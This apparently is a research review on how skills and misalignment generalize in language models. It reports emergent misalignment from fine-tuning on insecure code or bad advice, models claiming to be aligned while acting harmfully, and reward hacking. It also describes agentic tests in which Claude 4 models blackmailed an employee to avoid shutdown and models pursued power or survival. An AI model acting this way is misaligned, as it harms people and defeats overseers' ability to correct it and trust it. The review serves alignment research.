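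Sun scores each of a model's connections by the average effect that ablating it has on the model's performance, rather than dividing the connections into those inside a circuit and those outside it. To compare two groups of problems, Sun ranks the connections by score for each group and correlates the rankings. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between groups. If the task can be divided into groups in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average.

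Sun studied addition in Gemma 2 2B using 64 groups of problems, one for each combination of lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits. When a correlation of 0.6 or more counted as the same circuit, the groups formed about five families. One family consisted of sums of two equally long numbers, and another consisted of sums whose first number was much longer than the second.

The model's accuracy varied sharply between families. It got 70 percent of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47 percent when the shorter number came first. It got 67 percent right with two six-digit numbers, but only 22 percent when the second number had seven digits. Accuracy was higher with two seven-digit numbers, at 48 percent, even though those sums were longer.

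At a threshold of 0.4, however, all 64 groups formed a single family, so the same data could support a claim that all addition shares a circuit. That claim would hide the differences that matter for accuracy.

In Sun's second task, phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluated logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, parentheses don't affect the answer. The model still used different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its performance by 40 percent. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so the circuits should differ. The model did use different circuits for these, and its performance was steadier. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs call for the same method before they can use circuit stability to predict anything.

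The third task was to judge statements about sports, such as whether a soccer player could have scored a touchdown. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. But Sun divided these questions into groups at random, so the groups did not require different skills. The higher stability mainly means that the circuit varied less between samples of questions.

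These results are correlations from a few small models, and in the addition experiment Sun measured the circuits and the accuracy on the same kinds of sums. To test whether stability predicts how far a skill generalizes, researchers could measure stability in several models as they add numbers of up to five digits, then predict which models will add eight-digit numbers correctly.

### Skill that data can buy

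François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer with enough data or built-in knowledge can get a system to almost any level of skill at a particular task. That skill is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with a different task. For example, two programs might play a card game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. We would expect the quicker learner to do better at a new game.

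Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the ability to learn, particularly on unknown tasks, according to a summary by ARC Prize, the organization that runs his tests. A system scores higher on his formal measure if it copes with situations unlike those it has met, and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it needed to do so. By this standard, good scores in both mathematics and programming might show only that a developer supplied enough prior knowledge and training data for each skill.

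Chollet uses unfamiliar tasks in his tests to try to exclude skill that comes from training on similar tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner of a public competition scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner.

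A task can be new to a model and still be of a familiar kind. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the right colors for ARC grids without being told them, which suggests that they had trained on ARC data. Narrow systems can also do fairly well. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network scored 13.33 percent on the public tasks. Success on unfamiliar grids is therefore evidence that a system can solve other such grids, but not necessarily that it can solve other kinds of tasks.

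Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a series of moves. When the benchmark launched on March 25, 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100 percent and frontier AI scored 0.26 percent. At the start of May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

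ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent by September, using a harness (the software that connects the model to the game) that preserved its private reasoning between moves. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, its best score was 62.7 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with its own harness and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

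Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it succeeded. Astra's low move count is much closer to what Chollet asked for than a high score alone, because the number of moves measures how much experience of the game the model needed.

### Learning from what is in front of the model

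These results support a reply to Chollet. A language model can learn *in context*, meaning that it adapts to examples, instructions and feedback in its current text without changing its weights. The reply is that a model with enough breadth and this ability can pick up a new task about as quickly as a person, and that how much training it originally needed then matters little, since people also bring years of experience to a new game.

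*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that learned each ARC-AGI-3 game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. Efficient learning is therefore possible without one dominant mechanism, and some of the learning ability belongs to the whole system, not just to the model.

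The reply shows that breadth gained through extensive training can make later learning efficient, at least in games like these. It does not show that such a model is intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his measure would still count the enormous experience behind it. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will instead require new ideas.

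Transfer experiments can test learning ability too, if they measure how fast a model improves and not just how well it starts. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) used RL to train a model to solve math problems over four turns of conversation with a teacher. On programming problems, the trained model's first attempts were no better than the original's, but it improved more with feedback over the following turns. Better programming knowledge or a tidier answer format should have raised the first score as well, so this is good evidence that some mechanism for using feedback works in both math and programming, though in both the teacher had access to correct answers or test results.

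## Whether misalignment learned in one domain spreads through a common mechanism

Training on one task can spread harmful behaviour to others, just as it can spread skill. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

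*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced cleaner versions by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In one medical example, the assistant tells someone that taking any dietary supplement immediately disqualifies them from donating blood. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these models, with 14 billion parameters, gave up to 40 percent misaligned answers while staying 99 percent coherent. In most of these studies, a second model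 scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense.

If these models all misbehave through one mechanism, a researcher who finds it in one model should be able to use it to correct another. Several groups have tried this, and their experiments are the clearest direct test of whether a shared mechanism lets an intervention transfer between models.

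### Finding and removing a misalignment direction

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, find a direction in four steps that are typical of this research:

1. Collect a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 50 questions.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on every answer and record the activity in the residual stream after one layer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
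3. Subtract the average for the aligned answers from the average for the misaligned ones.
4. Divide the result by its length to get a vector *v* of length 1.

To remove the direction, an experimenter replaces the activity *h* at each token with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. If *v* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), this leaves (0, 4). The experimenter can also add a multiple of *v* to the original model's activity and check whether its answers become harmful. The direction captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, so it may reflect their style or subject as well as their harmfulness.

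If two models were fine-tuned from the same original model, researchers can compare their directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so even a similarity of 0.2 would be unlikely by chance.

### Three models trained on bad advice

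In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the similarities between their directions were above 0.8. Nadaf later examined the three models that Turner and colleagues had published, one for each kind of bad advice. Each consists of the same original model plus an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The three models scored 0.90 on an index of how closely the adapters' effects on internal activity agreed, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same size.

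To find the parts responsible, Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on the same three kinds of advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activity toward the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked among the top five of 368 in all three models. If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be 5³/368², or about 0.001. But the overlap could exceed chance without a shared mechanism for misalignment, because the three models started from the same weights and some heads might respond strongly to any fine-tuning.

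They next tested behaviour by replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output for those heads. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Percentage of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads restored | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads restored | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

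The finance and sports results are large, but the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The medical model's advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Two of the five heads in each set were not shared by all three models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the shared heads.

In a second experiment, Haseeb and Tahir isolated the three shared heads by copying their output from one misaligned model into another and measuring how strongly the recipient preferred misaligned answers. On average, the copied output had between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the recipient's own heads. Because this tests whether the heads are interchangeable, it is better evidence of a common mechanism than overlap between lists of components. Restoring the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical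 advice barely changed that model's preferences, which suggests that the heads do more than support general functioning.

### When the training data look like code

The evidence described so far comes from models trained on advice. Li and colleagues tested whether the directions would still be similar if the training data had a different format. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical direction and one from a model trained on insecure code was −0.04.

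They also rewrote the medical examples as programs, with the bad advice in what a function returned. In a Qwen model of similar size, the direction from the rewritten data had a similarity of 0.46 with the direction from the original medical data. The original medical direction was closer, at 0.80, to one from a model trained to state odd tastes in ordinary conversation, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Changing the format therefore altered the direction more than changing the subject did. Training on the code versions also produced about half as much misalignment, on average, as training on the advice versions.

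Li and colleagues then tried to use one model's direction to correct another model. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but removing the code model's direction raised it to 15.28 percent. They did not remove a random direction for comparison, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in general.

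An imaginary model with two dimensions shows how this could happen even if the two fine-tuned models shared a mechanism for harm. The first number measures harmfulness, and the second measures how much the text resembles advice rather than code. Suppose the medical direction is (1, 1) and the code direction is (1, −1). Both contain harmfulness, but their similarity is 0 because the difference in format cancels out the harmfulness they share. If the medical model's activity is (1, 3), removing the code direction changes it to (2, 2), which doubles the harmfulness.

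There is some reason to think real code directions are mixed in this way. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures the effect of insecure-code training by how often code appears in answers to questions unrelated to programming. A direction that controls this rate could partly represent "write code". In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) split the activity for insecure code and for toxic text into several components. The main component for toxic text closely matched the second component for code, as we would expect if the two shared something that was not the largest part of the code direction.

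The failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared component, but it shows that a developer can make one model worse by assuming that a direction found in another model is the mechanism in both.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they ran 822 questions through each model before any harmful training and measured how far the model's activity for each question was from its average for the training prompts. After the harmful training, questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training.

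The −0.73 overstates how well distance would predict scores for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which cancels out much of the variation. Distance was also a poor predictor of the effect of rewording a question or adding random tokens to the end, even though such changes could greatly alter how harmful the answer was. But the basic finding has independent support from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which also found that a model's activity on a question before harmful training predicts how aligned its answer will be afterwards.

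The correlation with distance is compatible with a common mechanism. A model could have one mechanism for harmful answers that activates more strongly when a question resembles the training data. Distance would then predict where the mechanism operates, but we couldn't infer from it whether the model has one mechanism or several.

Prompts can resemble each other in subject or in task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) and training a model on each of the twelve resulting datasets. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, and it was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on. However, it spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because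 both involve telling the user what to do.

### The persona explanation

The most popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on a bad character. To predict text, the model has to learn to imitate many kinds of writer, including villains and liars. Someone who gives bad advice in one area is more likely to behave badly in others, so it is efficient for the model to represent the writer's character once and use it everywhere. When fine-tuning then rewards bad medical advice, strengthening a malicious character improves the predictions on every example, and that character also affects the model's answers about money, crime and the future of humanity.

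A calculation shows why the security course should make a difference. Suppose that 1 percent of the writers a model can imitate are malicious, and that a malicious writer is 50 times as likely as any other to put a security flaw in someone's program without mentioning it. One such program raises the probability that the writer is malicious from 1 percent to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, both kinds of writer are about equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at about 1 percent. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect without performing this calculation explicitly.

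Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after harmful training. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was more active in all the misaligned models they examined, whether they had been trained on advice or code. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some reasoning models' chains of thought.

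This is the best evidence that the sharing extends beyond advice. It doesn't prove there is a single mechanism, because Wang and colleagues found ten influential features, and the code model had the most distinctive pattern of activity across them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

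Nadaf tested the explanation by identifying a persona before any harmful training. Nadaf gave a model with 14 billion parameters the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code. The four sets overlapped far more than random ones would.

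Removing these persona directions throughout training on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to 0, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. The intervention may have prevented the model from adopting any bad persona, instead of only stopping misalignment from spreading. When Nadaf removed the directions after training, misalignment fell by only about a third.

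Nadaf's own training runs on code also fit the explanation badly. If the model was drawing conclusions about the writer's intentions, the educational version should have done less damage than the insecure code. Instead, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those trained on the insecure version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder toward misalignment with the insecure version, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect common to both.

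### Models that misbehave and call themselves aligned

A model with a consistent bad character should choose a description of a misaligned AI as the better match for itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six harmful datasets and asked each copy whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit it better. The copies trained on the medical, financial and sports datasets chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though the security and legal copies were among the most harmful of the six.

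Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different data produce different versions of the persona. A villain persona might lie about being a villain, but that wouldn't explain why only some of the models lie. Their results also suggest that format doesn't explain all the differences, because the security and legal datasets consist of advice, yet models trained on them described themselves as the code model did. However, a preliminary analysis found that a classifier trained to detect harmful behaviour from one model's activity also worked on the others. The models may therefore share a representation of harm but describe themselves differently.

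Li and colleagues object to the persona explanation on other grounds. They instructed ordinary models to act evil and found that the harmfulness of the answers had almost no correlation, on average, with distance from the insecure-code training data (−0.08). For models trained on that data, the average correlation was −0.75. But the correlation for instructed models varied widely. In Olmo, it was −0.66, compared with −0.65 after harmful training, so this test could not distinguish instruction from training. In Gemma, it was 0.69, compared with −0.84 after harmful training. The results therefore support the objection in some models but not all.

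*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found just as much of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. After they subtracted each dataset's average, a single component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variance in these changes. Because of that subtraction, the component mainly reflects that some models changed much more than others. Like a general factor in test scores, it is not evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism inside any one model.

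Their other results show that a single score can leave out much of how training changes a model's behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Training on insecure code produced an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared them directly.

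### How far the results conflict

Most of the results are compatible. Nadaf's index of 0.90 and the heads that Haseeb and Tahir found both come from models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and Li and colleagues also found high agreement between directions from advice. These studies varied the subject but not the task, and Askin and colleagues found that changing the task is what limits the spread of misalignment. The positive studies therefore support a common mechanism for bad advice, at least in the models they used, but they don't show whether other harmful training uses it.

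The evidence across formats is mixed. The toxic persona feature and the classifier for harmful behaviour both suggest that models trained on code and models trained on advice have something in common. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that directions from code, medical, financial and sports training can each make the same model broadly misaligned. But four different directions could each have this effect. I think some representation of harmful behaviour is probably common to both formats, but the directions researchers usually extract mix it with much that is specific to the data.

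A fairer test would use the medical advice that Li and colleagues rewrote as code. Because the two versions have the same content, an experimenter could restore the three shared heads in a model trained on the code version and check whether it gives misaligned answers less often. If it did, and restoring random heads had no such effect, the mechanism would extend beyond advice. The experimenter could also remove the part of each direction that distinguishes code from prose and compare what is left. In the two-dimensional example, this would reveal the component that the directions share despite their similarity of 0.

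### Corrections that cross formats

Retraining seems to carry over better than removing a direction. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on a small number of correct answers about health. After 35 steps, 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned, close to the 0.1 percent they got by retraining on secure code. But the model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining had stopped the misalignment from spreading without fully reversing the effects of the original training.

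This success across formats is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks. Many of the test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble health questions more than programming ones. We would therefore expect training on good health advice to improve the answers even if health advice and code shared no mechanism. Askin and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that aligned examples of almost any task reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it. This may be because the original aligned behaviour remains largely intact after such brief training, and many kinds of good example can bring it back.

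Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and most of the apparently rapid realignment disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Nadaf replies that the difference in length came from the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated themselves, so the criticism may not apply to earlier studies.

A related kind of misalignment is much harder to correct with general examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others can check it. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data. The same effect occurred with gender equality and physical safety, but the misalignment directions for the three domains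 were nearly at right angles to one another.

With no common direction, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, but adding 50 good examples about privacy brought the problem back to its original level. This fits the idea that a general correction needs a common mechanism, and that without one a developer has to find out which domains are affected and supply examples for each. The comparison with emergent misalignment is not exact, because Bakman and colleagues mixed the good examples into the original training instead of using them for repair afterwards.

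## Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

Alignment training teaches a model to behave well in a limited set of situations, and developers hope that it will behave well in others. Whether it does may depend on how the model's goals relate to its abilities. A satnav takes the destination as an input, so improving its route-finding helps a driver fleeing a bank robbery as much as one heading to a hospital. Similarly, if a language model uses one planning mechanism for every goal, improving that mechanism will make the model more capable at many tasks without making its goals any better.

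### Why abilities might generalise further than values

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which some AI system eventually starts to work well in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, but its alignment does not carry over as far. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with different training tend to end up with similar abilities. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into. What a system is trying to achieve remains a "free parameter", and no comparable well draws its goals toward the ones its developers prefer.

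Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, so that people will later be able to shut it down. The company also trains the AI out of assuming that bad situations are unlikely. When the AI becomes far more capable, it keeps the lesson about bad situations, because realistic expectations help with any goal, but it loses the lesson about shutdown, because it can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. Soares's main analogy is human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but gave them a desire for sex and food rather than for descendants as such. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

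*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds that abilities tend to correct themselves. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that the answers to problems with logarithms usually start with 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and ignore the habit next time. Now suppose flawed data has taught a model to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. If the model notices that it wants to make people dependent, nothing in the outside world shows that this desire is a mistake. Whether the model tries to change it depends on what else the model already wants.

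This is a good explanation of why training might produce shared mechanisms for abilities but not for values. Its weak point is the assumption that goals are a separate setting, like the destination in a satnav. A language model learns about goals and abilities from the same text, and research on personas suggests that one representation of character can affect answers on many subjects.

### Replies to Soares

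Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train a model on human feedback, the component that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. Models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people love to discuss them. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad, but it has no equally easy remedy when it is unsure how to achieve something.

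These points make it likely that a capable model will know what people value. But Soares had already written that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence about how hard alignment is, since a system can understand a value without acting on it. Millidge also concedes that a system trained to get high scores from a judge may find the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 bad plans, and its mistakes are independent, a planner that tries 1,000 bad plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

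Quintin Pope objected in 2023 to the comparison with evolution. As Byrnes (2025) summarises the objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, human abilities leapt ahead because people, unlike other animals, could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Language models already learn from human knowledge, so on this view we should not expect a second leap of that kind. Byrnes replies that progress also requires selecting good ideas and building on them, and that AI systems able to do all of this by themselves could go far beyond what people know.

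Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, and instead imagines a designer who gave people their basic drives 100,000 years ago. The drives worked well in Africa at the time, but people then invented ice cream, video games and contraception, and the same drives led to behaviour the designer had not foreseen. This happened because people kept changing their own circumstances, as a capable AI might. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace are less pessimistic about the human case, pointing out that most people still want children and that humanity has not died out.

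According to Byrnes, the optimists assume that an AI has a robust motive to be helpful or obedient, which can guide it in many situations. The pessimists doubt that the motive would survive large changes in the AI's ideas and options. Soares expected models to keep improving on alignment tests before the leap and did not think this should reassure anyone, so the prediction is hard to test in advance. Researchers can test a more modest claim by training a model to behave well in one setting and observing it in another.

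### From conversation to action

Many of these tests go beyond conversation and have the model work as an agent that can send emails, run programs or use other tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers about an imaginary situation are poor evidence of what an agent would do in a real one. For example, a questionnaire might ask a model whether it would secretly copy itself if its company were going to replace it tomorrow. A real agent might have to work out that it will be replaced from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would list its options. The agent also acts over many steps, and its software structures its reasoning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that alignment training has the same problem if it consists of short conversations, but they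 consider the size of the gap an open question.

In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a model that had learned to reward hack, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task, and had become misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations but not in agentic tasks. This finding was about behaviour, so the model could have had separate mechanisms for the two settings, or one mechanism that the agentic tasks did not activate.

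*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Claude 4, an earlier generation of Anthropic's models. In one test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the employee. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned from fiction about how an AI behaves in such a story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

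### Training on reasons as well as actions

Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to lower this rate. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered it only to 15 percent. Training on new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 percent. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the reasoning probably made most of the difference. With nearly three times as much data of the second kind, the rate was about 1 percent.

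Training on a twenty-eighth as much data of a different kind matched that result. In these examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Each answer went through a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

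The two kinds of training differed more on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those cases. Training on cases like the test seems to have taught models to behave well mostly in similar cases.

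The advice and the blackmail test both involved someone who could reach a goal by unethical means. They differed in who faced the dilemma and whether the model could act. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can carry over from conversation to action, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to a different kind of moral problem. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, and acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms involved. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

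de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler habit. They trained a small model to put its final answers to math problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3 percent of those answers. When each training example also began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. However, a sentence about the question being part of a larger set, which did not mention boxes, raised it to 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy could not explain this.

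So a reason can help a habit carry over to new situations, but some of the benefit may come from other changes to the examples. In the same study, more explicit reasoning also strengthened a tendency to argue against being shut down, so reasons can evidently spread unwanted behaviour too.

### A model that writes its own dilemmas

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also trained a model only on single questions and answers and then tested it as an agent. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a *model spec*, a document describing how it should behave, which they had adapted from Claude's constitution and other material. Their method has four main steps:

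1. The model writes pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action.
2. It writes a list of criteria for a good answer to each dilemma and checks the criteria against the spec.
3. It answers each dilemma 16 times with the spec in view. As judge, it then picks the answer that best meets the criteria, from those that fully comply with the spec.
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to give the chosen answers without seeing the spec.

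Another version replaces the last two steps with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model scores its own answers against both the criteria and the spec. The table gives the results on four tests, including the blackmail scenario and two similar ones, which appear under the name Agentic Misalignment.

| Test | Before | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment: unethical actions (%) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
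| InstrumentalEval: pursuit of power or survival (%) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests carried out (score) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| SycophancyEval: correct answers after a user objects (%) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

The format changed from a single answer in training to many steps with tools in testing, while the model and its intended values stayed the same. Supervised training removed 95 percent of the unethical actions in the first test, 65 percent of the power-seeking, 35 percent of the harmfulness on AgentHarm and only 13 percent of the wrong answers under pressure. If all four faults came mainly from one mechanism and the training had repaired it, we would expect the improvements to be more even.

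The RL experiments also suggest more than one cause. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only compliance with the spec, harmfulness on AgentHarm rose to 26.7. When they rewarded only the criteria for each dilemma, it fell to 16.1, but the model improved little on Agentic Misalignment. The model needed both rewards to improve on both tests. The experiments measured only behaviour, so we cannot tell from them how many mechanisms changed.

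Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also found broad gains when they used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they report that the model improved on dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including in fields the training had not covered.

### Documents about good behaviour

Before fine-tuning a model, developers can also try to shape how it expects an AI to behave. In *alignment midtraining*, they continue the original training on articles, stories and other documents about how an AI should behave, before teaching the model to converse. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specs. Examples of good behaviour often fit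 several motives, and the documents can affect which motive the model learns.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training it on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AI. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour.

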